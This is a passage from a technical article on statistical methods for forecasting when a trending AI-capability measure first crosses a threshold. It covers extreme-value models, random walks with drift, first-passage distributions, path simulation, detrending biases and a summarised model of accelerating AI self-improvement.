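| Doubling time | Observations | Slope-to-noise ratio | Trend crossing | Median first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | one every 3 months | 1.5 | month 13.5 | month 15 |
| 4 months | one a month | 0.5 | month 13.5 | month 13 |
| 4 months | four a month | 0.125 | month 13.5 | month 11.5 |
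| 40 months | one a month | 0.05 | month 135 | month 107 |

With quarterly observations, the first crossing tends to come after the trend itself crosses, because there are no observations between months 12 and 15. With four observations a month, it tends to come two months before. In practice, more frequent observations make the first crossing earlier only up to a point, since scores a week apart would often come from the same systems and share their deviations. Splitting a monthly series into weekly readings of the same models therefore adds hardly any new chances of an early crossing.

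The dates in the table are also calculated as if the slope were known. A forecaster has to estimate it, and an error in the estimate shifts the whole distribution.

### Maxima and excesses

The calculation so far needs the distribution of every deviation. Flood engineers often have a long daily record but care only about its highest values, and they do not trust the normal distribution to describe values more extreme than any on record. Extreme-value theory handles this case by modelling the extremes directly.

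The block-maximum method divides the record into blocks, such as years, and keeps only the highest value in each. If a block contains many independent observations from one distribution, then under mild conditions its maximum approximately follows a generalized extreme-value distribution, usually shortened to GEV. TU Delft's *The integrated approach* gives its cumulative distribution as

G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

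The location μ sets where the maxima lie and the scale σ sets how widely they spread, though μ is not the mean and σ is not the standard deviation. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values remain possible. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit. The case ξ = 0, between these two, is the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)}. Some hydrologists, including Shin and colleagues, write ξ with the opposite sign, so it helps to check a source's sign convention before copying a fitted value.

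To allow for a trend, the forecaster lets the parameters change with time. A common choice is

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t,  log σ(t) = σ₀ + σ₁t,  ξ constant

The slope μ₁ shifts the distribution of maxima over time, and σ₁ widens or narrows it. Modelling the logarithm of σ(t) keeps σ(t) positive. The shape parameter stays constant because even a stationary record contains little information about it. The same product formula as before then gives the date, with pₜ = 1 − Gₜ(c) for each block.

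The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value above some high level u instead of one per block. This u is a modelling choice, not the capability threshold c, and normally lies well below it. The excesses over u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, for which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σᵤ is the scale of the excesses and ξ is the same shape as in the GEV. The expected number of exceedances of c in a block, λₜ, is the expected number above u times the chance that such an excess carries on past c. If exceedances arrive independently, as in a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in the block is

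pₜ = 1 − exp(−λₜ)

and this again goes into the product formula. Dell'Aira and colleagues use this link to convert one model into the other when both have trends.

Counting time in blocks dates each crossing to the end of its block, which makes the expected wait longer than in continuous time. In a stationary record, Langbein's 1949 formula relates the expected wait T in blocks to the continuous wait A by 1/T = 1 − exp(−1/A), and for rare events the difference approaches half a block. Dell'Aira and colleagues argue that the formula remains valid under any trend if both waits are calculated with the trend included. But with a steep trend it can only be approximate. If a crossing were almost impossible before 13.9 months and almost certain immediately after, the continuous wait would be 13.9 months and the monthly count 14, but the formula gives 14.4.

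The choice between maxima and excesses can matter a lot when a trend is extrapolated. In *Return level estimations for extreme rainfall over the Iberian Peninsula*, Acero, Parey and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to daily rainfall at 76 gauges from 1961 to 2010. When they ignored trends and used all days, the two methods agreed on the 20-year level everywhere except at one gauge in winter. When they fitted linear trends and extended them to 2020, the methods disagreed at 10 gauges in autumn, 11 in winter and 5 in spring. Acero and colleagues trust the excesses more, because fixed blocks include some values that are not extreme, such as the wettest day of a dry season. But the excess method requires a choice of u. The estimates are noisy if u is too high, because few values remain, and biased if it is too low, because the Pareto approximation fails.

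### Fitting and checking a model with a trend

Forecasters usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For block maxima z₁, …, zₘ, write yₜ = 1 + ξ(zₜ − μ(t))/σ(t). The computer then maximises

ℓ = −Σ [ log σ(t) + (1 + 1/ξ) log yₜ + yₜ^(−1/ξ) ]

with every yₜ positive. The trend and the tail are estimated together, so a large value can count partly as evidence of a steeper trend and partly as evidence of a heavier tail.

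Shin and colleagues report, however, that maximum likelihood is often too sensitive to large values near the end of a record. This matters for an AI capability series with one exceptionally high recent result. Their alternative combines robust regression for the trend with L-moments, which are averages built from ranked values and are less sensitive to single outliers.

Felici, Lucarini and colleagues (2006), in *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, used a likelihood-ratio test on nested models to decide how many trend terms to include. They doubled the gain in the log-likelihood ℓ from the extra terms and compared it with a chi-squared distribution. In one case, they added a trend in scale to a model that already had a trend in location. The doubled gain was 3.64, below the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so they kept the simpler model.

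Checking the fit needs an extra step, because each maximum comes from a different distribution and a plain histogram would mix them. The remedy is to transform every maximum with its own fitted parameters:

z̃ₜ = (1/ξ) log yₜ

If the model is right, all m transformed values follow the standard Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)). The forecaster sorts them and plots the jth smallest against −log(−log(j/(m + 1))), its predicted value under that distribution. The points should lie close to the diagonal. A bend at the upper end suggests that the model has the wrong tail. Plotting the transformed values against time also helps, since any remaining drift means the model has missed part of the trend.

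A good plot shows only that the model is compatible with the data. Felici and colleagues stress that other models may fit equally well, and that without a general theorem for series with trends, there is no theoretical reason to prefer one of them. There is only one observed maximum per year, so nobody can check any year's distribution on its own.

### When extreme-value models are worth using

These models help most when each block has many observations and the threshold is far out in the tail, because the date then depends on the tail's exact shape. Suppose there is no trend and the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean. Normal deviations exceed it about once in 31,600 observations. Logistic deviations with the same standard deviation, which look similar in the middle but have a heavier tail, exceed it about once in 1,400.

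The same switch from normal to logistic deviations barely changes the results in the running example. The chance of a crossing is 32% by month 12 and 58% by month 13, compared with 34% and 60% for normal deviations, and the average crossing time is still 13.0 months. The effect is small because the trend gets close to the threshold before very large deviations have had much chance to cause a crossing. By month 13 the trend is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the threshold. Even on the trend that is a tenth as steep, logistic deviations only move the median crossing time from 107 months to 105.

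Extreme-value models also need more data than AI evaluations provide. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks covered 26 AI systems. Taking yearly maxima from 2019 to 2026 would leave a forecaster with eight values to fit the five parameters of the GEV model above. Felici and colleagues used at least 100 maxima for every fit. Even with 100, the uncertainty in the shape parameter was as large as the estimate when the trend was fastest.

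A forecaster also doesn't need a GEV model just because several systems appear each month. If ten systems appear each month with independent deviations around the same trend, the chance that none reaches the threshold is (1 − pₜ)¹⁰, which can go into the product formula. The median first crossing then moves from month 13 to month 11. The GEV becomes useful when the distribution of individual scores is unknown and the blocks are large enough for its approximation to hold. Suppose an AI company logs thousands of agent runs a day and wants to know when one will first run without help for far longer than any so far. Its position is closer to the hydrologist's than that of someone with a chart of 26 models.

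### The trend dilemma

A trend has to be fast enough to detect but slow enough for the theory behind the maxima to apply. Felici and colleagues, who call this the trend dilemma, found it in a simplified computer model of the atmosphere at middle latitudes. They slowly raised the model's temperature difference between equator and pole and recorded the highest total energy in each simulated year.

At the slowest rate of change, the best fit to 100 yearly maxima had no trend, and its extrapolation was completely wrong. Fits to 500 and 1,000 maxima mostly agreed with one based on 2,000. More data did not always help. The models fitted stretches of 1,000 years, but none fitted 5,000 years, because the atmosphere's response to the changing temperature contrast was not a simple function of time over so long a period.

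The slope-to-noise ratio shows how quickly a trend becomes detectable. In the running example, the slope of a straight line fitted to monthly observations is more than twice its standard error after 6 observations. With a tenth of that slope and the same noise, this takes 27 observations, and with a hundredth it takes 125.

The theorem for maxima assumes that all the observations in a block come from about the same distribution, but a fast trend can change the distribution within a block. Felici and colleagues argue that a GEV model remains reasonable if conditions stay nearly constant for long enough to sample them properly. They call this the adiabatic hypothesis and admit that it is heuristic.

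AI capability rises quickly relative to its deviations from the trend. In the running example, the trend rises by three doublings, or six standard deviations, in a year, so the highest of 12 monthly observations almost always comes from the second half of the year. A yearly maximum would therefore mostly reflect the trend's level in the last few months. Shorter blocks reduce the drift but contain fewer observations, and a monthly block contains only one. The block maximum is then the observation itself, and we can compute its exceedance probability from the deviation distribution F without extreme-value theory.

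## Computing the date when shocks accumulate

When shocks accumulate, each value builds on the one before, so the forecaster can't multiply monthly probabilities and has to model how the series moves. In the random walk with drift from the first section, now with ν for the average monthly rise, the value after t months is

Xₜ = X₀ + νt + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ

Here X₀ is today's value and the u's are independent monthly shocks with standard deviation σ, so the spread around the trend after t months is σ√t. With σ = 0.5 doublings, the spread in the running example is 0.5 doublings after one month, as before, but 1.7 doublings after twelve. The twelve-month spread is a factor of 3.3 in either direction, compared with 1.4 when deviations are independent.

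### Telling the two kinds of series apart

The two models differ in how much of a deviation survives to the next observation:

eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If φ is 0, deviations are independent. If φ is 1, shocks are permanent, and statisticians say the series has a unit root. If φ is between 0 and 1, shocks fade. At φ = 0.9, for example, each shock loses a tenth of its remaining size every month.

Unit-root tests assume that φ is 1 and look for evidence against it. The best known, the Dickey–Fuller test, regresses each change in the series on the previous level and on time. It rejects the random walk if the coefficient on the previous level is clearly negative, which means that high values tend to fall back towards the trend. A failure to reject in a short series is only weak evidence for a random walk, because the test may have had too little data to detect that tendency.

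With enough data, the correlation between neighbouring changes can distinguish independent deviations from a random walk. If deviations are fully independent, an unusually high March makes the change into March large and the change out of it small, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a random walk the correlation is zero. Twelve monthly observations give 11 changes, and the estimated correlation then has a standard error of about 0.3 if the series is a random walk. The estimate would have to be below about −0.6 to rule out a random walk at the 5% level, and a series with fully independent deviations usually wouldn't produce one that low. With 40 changes the cut-off is about −0.3, and the estimate for such a series would fall below it more than nine times in ten.

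A mixture of measurement error and accumulating shocks is even harder to identify. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.1 doublings. The correlation between neighbouring changes is then −0.49, which nobody could distinguish from the −0.5 produced by measurement error alone with a few years of data. But after 25 months the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, as large as that of the measurement error, and it keeps growing.

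Forecast errors at long lead times are better evidence of whether shocks accumulate. A forecaster can hide the end of the record, forecast it from the rest and check whether the errors grow with the lead time. They don't grow if the deviations from a known trend are independent, but in a random walk the typical error twelve months ahead is about 3.5 times the typical error one month ahead. The amount of data again limits the test, since a two-year record contains only two twelve-month stretches that don't overlap.

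### Pooling many short series

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, got around this by combining many technologies. Their series were yearly costs or prices, often only 15 or 20 points long, and they considered most of them much too short for unit-root tests. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer.

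They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with its own drift and volatility. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the last few yearly changes before it and forecast every later year in the record. With five changes per estimate, they made 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for at most 20 years ahead.

If the drift is the average of the last m changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated variance of one year's change, is

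(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The factor in front allows for a poorly estimated variance. With five yearly changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, but 20 years ahead the drift error makes up four fifths of the bracket. Extending the history from five changes to 16 reduces the expected squared error at 20 years from 200 to 52.

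The errors grew with lead time at about the predicted rate, but their squares were about twice as large as a plain random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond therefore let neighbouring shocks overlap:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and the v's are independent shocks. A positive θ means that part of each year's shock repeats in the same direction a year later. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the forecast errors at nearly all lead times. Because the real forecasts overlap, their errors aren't independent, so Farmer and Lafond tested this value by simulating copies of the whole dataset and running the same forecasts on them. The test clearly rejected θ = 0 but not θ = 0.63.

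The evidence for the exact value of θ is weaker. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging the results gave only 0.25, which the same test rejected. Some of the overlap may also come from the data, because many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates this kind of correlation.

The results favour accumulating shocks over independent deviations. Farmer and Lafond report that short-term forecasts were less accurate in an earlier study by Nagy and colleagues, which fitted trends with independent deviations to similar data. Using longer histories, up to the 16 changes in the main comparison, also reduced the errors about as much as expected if the drift is constant. But the technologies were selected because their costs fell significantly over the full record, which a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known. This selection makes steady progress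 look somewhat more reliable than it was. Even in this favourable sample, progress more than a decade ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with volatility rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement. If this holds for AI, a shorter doubling time comes with larger shocks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it the world has produced so far.

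### The distribution of the first crossing

For a random walk that the forecaster can watch continuously, known as Brownian motion with drift, the first-passage date has an exact distribution. Let a be the gap between today's value and the threshold. If the drift is upward, the date follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

f(t) = a/(σ√(2πt³)) · exp(−(a − νt)²/(2σ²t))

The crossing time has mean a/ν and variance aσ²/ν³. The mean equals the trend-crossing date, whatever the volatility, because a path that has just reached the threshold has risen by exactly a, and at ν a month this takes a/ν months on average.

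In the running example, a is 3.38 doublings, ν is 0.25 doublings a month and σ is 0.5 doublings per square-root month. The mean time to the crossing is 13.5 months, and the standard deviation is 7.4 months, compared with 1.5 months when deviations are independent. The distribution has a long tail towards late dates. The most likely time to the crossing is 8.8 months, the median is 11.8 months, and the central 80% runs from about 6 to 23 months.

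The chance that the crossing has happened by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((νt − a)/(σ√t)) + exp(2νa/σ²) · Φ((−νt − a)/(σ√t))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the exceedance probability at time t. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and has fallen back below.

The second term is the chance that a path has crossed the threshold and fallen back below it. Flipping the part of such a path after the crossing upside down gives a path that ends above the threshold. Without drift, the two paths are equally likely, so a path is as likely to have crossed and fallen back as to end above the threshold, and the chance of having crossed is exactly twice the exceedance probability. With upward drift, the flipped part drifts downward. The second Φ is the chance that a path with downward drift throughout ends above the threshold, and the exponential factor corrects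 for the stretch before the crossing, where the drift was upward.

At month 12, the first term is 41%. In the second term, a path with reversed drift has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of ending above the threshold, and multiplying this by the correction factor of 869 gives 10%. The chance of having crossed by month 12 is therefore 51%. The table compares this with the results for independent deviations and monthly observations.

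| Month | Above the threshold now | Has crossed at least once | Has crossed, independent deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 22% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 41% | 51% | 34% |
| 18 | 70% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 24 | 86% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Accumulating shocks make both early and late crossings more likely. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independent deviations would nearly rule out both a crossing in the first nine months, which has a 30% chance, and a wait of more than two years, which has a 9% chance.

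As the series approaches the threshold, the expected wait shrinks in proportion to the gap, but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the gap, so the uncertainty grows relative to the wait. Half a doubling below the threshold, the expected wait is two months and the standard deviation is 2.8 months. A higher threshold spreads out the distribution of crossing times, which Bach and colleagues also found when they simulated weather-forecast errors.

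The series is certain to cross the threshold eventually unless its drift is downward. With no drift, though, the expected wait is infinite. With a downward drift of size |ν|, the chance that the series ever crosses is exp(−2|ν|a/σ²). If the running example drifted down by 0.25 doublings a month, this chance would be about 0.1%.

The solar example in Farmer and Lafond's paper shows why the second term matters. They considered a competing technology that starts at a third of the price of solar modules and doesn't get cheaper on average. With solar prices falling by about 10% a year, the exceedance probability, which is the chance that solar is cheaper at a given date, reaches 50% after about 11 years. If the competitor's price is fixed and solar follows a plain random walk with known drift and Farmer and Lafond's estimated volatility of 0.15, the chance that solar has been cheaper at least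 once by then is 59%.

### Using the formula with real observations

AI models appear at irregular intervals, so a forecaster must account for the time between them. In a random walk, a change over Δ months has mean νΔ and variance σ²Δ. The estimate of ν is the total rise divided by the total time, which depends only on the first and last observations. To estimate σ², the forecaster subtracts νΔ from each change, squares the result, divides by Δ, and averages over all changes.

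Measurement error can badly inflate this estimate. If each observation has an independent error with standard deviation s, the variance of a change is σ²Δ + 2s². Suppose the running example has only independent deviations of 0.5 doublings, but a forecaster treats it as a random walk. The forecaster would then estimate σ as 0.71 from the monthly changes, and the formula would give the crossing date a standard deviation of 10.4 months instead of the correct 1.5. The error is largest when observations are close together, because shocks have had little time to accumulate but the measurement error is the same. Comparing changes over one month with changes over six or twelve months helps separate the shocks from the measurement error.

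The formula also assumes continuous observation. With one observation a month, a path can rise above the threshold and fall back unnoticed. The first monthly observation above the threshold exceeds it by 0.36 doublings on average. Drift takes 1.4 months to cover that distance, so the mean first crossing moves from 13.5 to 15.0 months. The chance of an observed crossing by month 12 falls from 51% to about 46%. The median is month 13, the same as with independent deviations, but the spread is several times wider.

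### Simulating whole paths

Few realistic models have a formula for the first crossing. Simulation works for nearly all of them:

1. Choose a model for how the series moves from one observation to the next, and estimate its parameters.
2. Draw a complete path from today to the closing date of the question, with values at the dates when real observations will arrive.
3. Record the first date on which the path is at or above the threshold. If there is none, record that it did not cross.
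4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of all paths that first cross on a given date estimates the probability of that date.

With 10,000 simulated paths, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. The same program can combine accumulating shocks with measurement error, add Farmer and Lafond's overlap between shocks, or require two crossings in a row.

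Paths that have not crossed by the end of the simulation have to stay in the count. In the running example with continuous observation, 9% of paths have not crossed after 24 months. Dropping them would lower the average from 13.5 months to 11.9, because they are the slowest paths. If the simulation stops before nearly all paths have crossed, it is better to report the median, which requires only half of them to have crossed, along with the share that had not crossed.

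### Why a forecast for each date is not enough

Many forecasting tools produce a separate probability distribution for each future date instead of whole paths. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many series to forecast new ones. Two thirds of the models produced only a single value or a fixed-form distribution for each date. Neither output is enough to work out when a series will first cross a threshold.

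Forecasts for separate dates don't determine the chance of a crossing by the last date. Suppose the series has a 40% chance of being above the threshold in June and a 40% chance in July. The chance of a crossing by July is 40% if the series will be above the threshold in both months or in neither, 64% if the months are independent, and 80% if it can't be above the threshold in both. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that, in general, forecasts for separate dates are compatible with infinitely many joint distributions over those dates, which give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path.

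In the running example, the random walk's exceedance probabilities rise from nearly zero in month 1 to 41% in month 12. Putting them into the product formula for independent deviations gives an 86% chance of a crossing by month 12, but the correct figure for monthly observations is about 46%. The formula treats the months as independent, but a path that is well below the threshold in month 10 will probably still be below it in month 11. Without any assumption about dependence, the twelve probabilities imply only that the chance of a crossing by month 12 is between 41% and 100%.

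A fan chart shows a widening band of likely values around a forecast. Reading a range of crossing dates from the points where the band's edges reach the threshold is a similar mistake. In the running example, the central 80% of first crossings runs from 6 to 23 months, whereas the upper edge of an 80% band reaches the threshold after about 7 months and the lower edge after about 27.

Forecasters who have only a separate distribution for each date can link the distributions with a copula, a rule for how values on different dates move together, and then simulate paths. The rule has to come from past data or judgement, since the separate distributions contain no information about it. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that improved tools sometimes no longer provide this information. Amazon's Chronos model produced sampled paths, while its successors ChronosBolt and Chronos-2 are faster and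 more accurate but give only selected percentiles for each date.

Forecasts of a frontier series, which tracks the highest score so far, avoid the problem. This record cannot fall, so it is above the threshold at the end of December exactly when the first crossing has happened by then. The probabilities that the record is above the threshold at each date therefore give the distribution of the first crossing date. This works only for forecasts of the record itself, because the distribution of a single month's score does not determine the record's distribution.

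### When capability speeds up its own growth

In a random walk the drift stays the same however high the series climbs. If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, the drift should rise with the level. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out what randomness does to the timing in such a model. They started from an equation in a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues:

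dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

A is the quality of AI software and c sets the pace. The exponent ε is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If ε is positive, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which Li and colleagues call the explosion. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the equation stops being valid. Their central estimates give ε = 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one.

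Li and colleagues replaced this smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each one multiplies A by 1 + h, and the average wait for the next is proportional to A^(−ε). The explosion date is the sum of all the waits:

ζ = e₀/q₀ + e₁/(q₀ρ) + e₂/(q₀ρ²) + …

Here q₀ is the current rate of improvements per month, ρ = (1 + h)^ε is the factor by which each improvement raises that rate, and the e's are independent exponential waiting times with mean 1. The sum is finite if ε is positive and infinite otherwise, so in this model randomness affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does.

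With a current pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth equation gives a single date, 16.7 months away. The random version gives a distribution of dates that depends heavily on the size of the individual improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Mean | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
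| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The crossing date is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements than from many small ones, because there are fewer random waits between improvements to average out. The first waits affect the date most because they are the longest.

The same approach gives dates for ordinary thresholds if we add up the waits only through the improvement that crosses the threshold. Suppose the time horizon in the running example followed this law, with each improvement doubling it and a current average wait of four months. Going from 16 to at least 167 hours takes four doublings. With ε = 0.39, they take 11.2 months on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 months. Without feedback, they take 16 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months. The time horizon never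 falls in this model, so the probability that it has crossed the threshold by a given date equals the exceedance probability on that date.

The relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays constant as the explosion approaches. For doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected remaining time, even if the forecaster knows every parameter. Li and colleagues use this to calculate when a response has to begin. A response that takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months, but their starting doubling time is already shorter, at 4.5 months.

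Uncertainty about ε has a larger effect. The expected wait is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so values just above zero produce very long waits. If the probability density of ε doesn't fall to zero as ε approaches zero from above, the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain for every positive ε. The median remains usable. Using a published range for the returns to AI research, Li and colleagues found a 74% chance that ε is positive. If it is, the smooth equation gives a median wait of 17.3 months and a 15% chance of a wait longer than five years.

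An observer might not notice the acceleration until late. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer needs to see to distinguish accelerating from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. They assumed that the observer knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130, which arrive in about 6.6 months and leave about ten months before the explosion. If each is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, and the expected remaining time is then only 1.7 months. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion in a model without randomness, where feedback that is only just strong enough to amplify itself grows so slowly at first that its effect looks like ordinary acceleration.

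The explosion depends on improvements taking effect immediately. Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it speeds up research, A stays finite at every date, however short the delay. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so the series reaches any finite threshold.

Li and colleagues write that their numerical results "are not empirical forecasts of AI development". The size of an improvement largely determines the width of the distribution, but it doesn't correspond directly to anything in data. The model treats improvements as independent and always positive, keeps ε constant, and leaves out limits on computing power and data.

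## Removing the trend first, and the bias it can cause

Detrending removes the trend before modelling the data and adds it back at the end, whereas the methods in the previous two sections keep the trend in the model. Detrending can give exactly the same answer as a direct calculation, but a mistake in estimating the trend, modelling what remains or restoring the trend biases the forecast date earlier or later, depending on the mistake.

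### When removing the trend is harmless

Mentaschi, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2016), in *The transformed-stationary approach*, turned detrending into a complete method for extreme values. Let y(t) be the original series, T(t) its slowly changing trend and S(t) its slowly changing standard deviation. The first step is

x(t) = (y(t) − T(t)) / S(t)

The new series has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one throughout. The forecaster fits an ordinary extreme-value distribution to it, with constant location μₓ, scale σₓ and shape ξ, and then converts the result back:

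μ(t) = S(t) · μₓ + T(t),  σ(t) = S(t) · σₓ,  ξ unchanged

The alternative is to fit a time-varying distribution directly to y, with location S(t) · b + T(t) and scale S(t) · a, and choose the a and b that make the data most probable. Mentaschi and colleagues show that both methods give the same a and b. Since x is y minus T(t), divided by S(t), the probability density of each y is the density of the matching x divided by S(t). The two log-likelihoods therefore differ only by the sum of log S(t), which does not depend on a or b, so the same values maximize both. The argument also works for excesses over a high level, provided the forecaster transforms that level too.

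In the running example, the transformed threshold starts 6.8 standard deviations above zero and falls by half a standard deviation a month, so the average time to first crossing is again 13.0 months.

Mentaschi and colleagues tested the method on wave heights, water levels and river flows, and got results comparable to direct fits. The method also lets the forecaster inspect x before fitting anything to it. Subtracting a trend and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't guarantee a stationary series, because the correlation between neighbouring values may still change over time. Mentaschi and colleagues recommend checking that skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail weight) stay roughly constant.

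The two fits agree for a given T and S, but a forecaster has to estimate both, and errors in these estimates carry over into the forecast date. Mentaschi and colleagues use running averages, with a 30-year window for climate. At the end of a record, half of a centred window is missing. With a 12-month window in the running example, the last average would cover only about the latest six months. Its midpoint would be three months in the past, making it 0.75 doublings too low. Extending the trend from there at the right slope would give a date three months late.

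### Leaving the trend out, or leaving it in

The most basic mistake is to analyse the detrended series without adding the trend back. The threshold then stays 6.8 standard deviations away, so the measure appears never to cross it.

Forecasting when a measure will cross a fixed level requires adding the trend back, but judging whether a new AI model is surprisingly good for its release date means comparing it with the trend, so the trend should stay out. *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave could have evolved into a far more extreme event* makes the same distinction for ocean temperatures. It keeps the warming trend in its simulations because they are used to estimate how often future heatwaves will exceed present-day thresholds. Comparing events that are equally rare in their own climates would have required removing the trend.

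The opposite mistake is to leave the trend in the data and treat the whole record as one stationary sample. Suppose the forecaster in the running example pools the last 36 monthly observations and fits a normal distribution. Their mean is 4.4 doublings below today's trend level, because most of them are old. Their standard deviation is 2.6 doublings instead of 0.5, because it includes three years of growth. The threshold is 2.9 of these standard deviations above the mean, which gives a return period of about 50 years, whereas the right answer is 13 months.

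The two distortions partly cancel, because an out-of-date mean makes the threshold look too far away and an inflated spread makes it look closer. How much they cancel depends on the length of the record. Pooling 24 months gives a return period of about 325 years, and pooling 12 months gives about 90,000 years. Such a large change from dropping some of the oldest data is a clear sign of a trend in the sample.

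### Trends that bend too much or too little

A flexible trend can fit some of the random deviations as well as the real growth, which leaves residuals that vary too little. Fitting a four-parameter trend, such as a cubic curve, to 12 observations with independent deviations gives an average squared residual of only 8/12 of the true variance, so the estimated standard deviation is 18% too small. An event three standard deviations above the trend then appears to be 3.67 standard deviations above it, and its probability under a normal distribution is about 11 times too low. Subtracting a centred three-month running average as the trend reduces the standard deviation by the same 18%.

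In the running example, this error delays the average first crossing only from 13.0 to 13.4 months, because the trend largely determines when the measure crosses. On the trend a tenth as steep, it delays the median from month 107 to month 113. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by 8 instead of 12 removes the bias in the estimated variance, but only if the forecaster counts every parameter, including those tried while choosing the curve.

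A fitted trend can also be too rigid to follow a change in the growth rate. Suppose the time horizon doubled every seven months for a year and then every four months for another year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 24 months has a slope between the two rates and ends 0.32 doublings below the true level. It reaches 167 hours after another 18.9 months, instead of the 13.5 months it would take if the horizon kept doubling every four months. If growth had slowed instead, the line would be too steep and the forecast date too early.

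### Fitting the trend through a record

Forecasters are often prompted by a striking new result, which they then include in the data used to fit the trend. With 12 monthly observations, the last point pulls the end of a fitted straight line 29% of the way towards itself. Suppose the trend is at 16 hours today but the latest system, by luck, measures 45 hours, three standard deviations above the trend. The fitted slope rises from 0.25 to 0.31 doublings a month and the line ends 0.44 doublings too high, so the trend-crossing date moves from 13.5 to 9.6 months away. With 36 months of data, the same result moves the date by about a month.

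The record also looks less exceptional than it was. It is 2.1 standard deviations from the new line instead of three, so a 1-in-740 event appears to be about 1 in 58. A cubic curve fitted to 12 points moves 76% of the way toward the last one, leaving it 0.7 standard deviations from the curve, which would look like an ordinary month.

A similar problem arose when the global average sea surface temperature jumped to record levels in 2023 and 2024. A trend drawn through the jump would have suggested that warming had accelerated. *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* instead compared the jump with the existing warming rate and estimated that one this large happens about once in 512 years, with a 95% range of 205 to 1,185 years. In climate models, temperatures usually returned to their earlier path after such jumps.

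Leaving the record value out of the fit is a useful check, but dropping a point because it is high makes the estimated trend slightly too low. The fits with and without it are therefore best read as a range.

### When the spread changes

Subtracting a trend does not correct for a spread that grows with the level. The time horizon in the running example scatters by a constant ratio, so its standard deviation in hours is about 38% of the trend, or 6 hours today and 49 hours at month 12. A forecaster who subtracts the trend in hours and pools three years of residuals gets a standard deviation of about 1.9 hours, because the horizons were so short for most of that time. That small figure makes the first crossing look almost certain to come at month 14, when there is actually a 60% chance that it comes by month 13. Taking logarithms first or dividing by a changing S(t) avoids this problem.

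Logarithms don't help if the ratios become more scattered. Suppose the spread widens steadily from 0.5 doublings today to one doubling in a year, perhaps because laboratories start to specialise in different tasks. The average system still follows the same trend, but the first crossing comes after 11.6 months on average instead of 13.0. Because the best systems are improving faster than the average one, a trend fitted to the average gives a date that is too late. If the leading laboratories' results converged instead, the date would be too early.

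Charts of AI progress often have the reverse problem, because forecasters fit the trend to the frontier series instead of to all scores. In the running example, the best score so far is on average 0.25 doublings above the underlying trend, so a line through the frontier already includes the effect of lucky results. If forecasters then add the full scatter of individual scores around that line, they count the luck twice, which moves the average crossing date from 13 months to about 12.

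### A straight line through a random walk

Detrending with a line makes sense if the series keeps returning to that line. A random walk doesn't, but a line can still fit it well. The economists Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed in the 1980s that a regression on time explains about 44% of the variance of a random walk with no drift, however long the series is.

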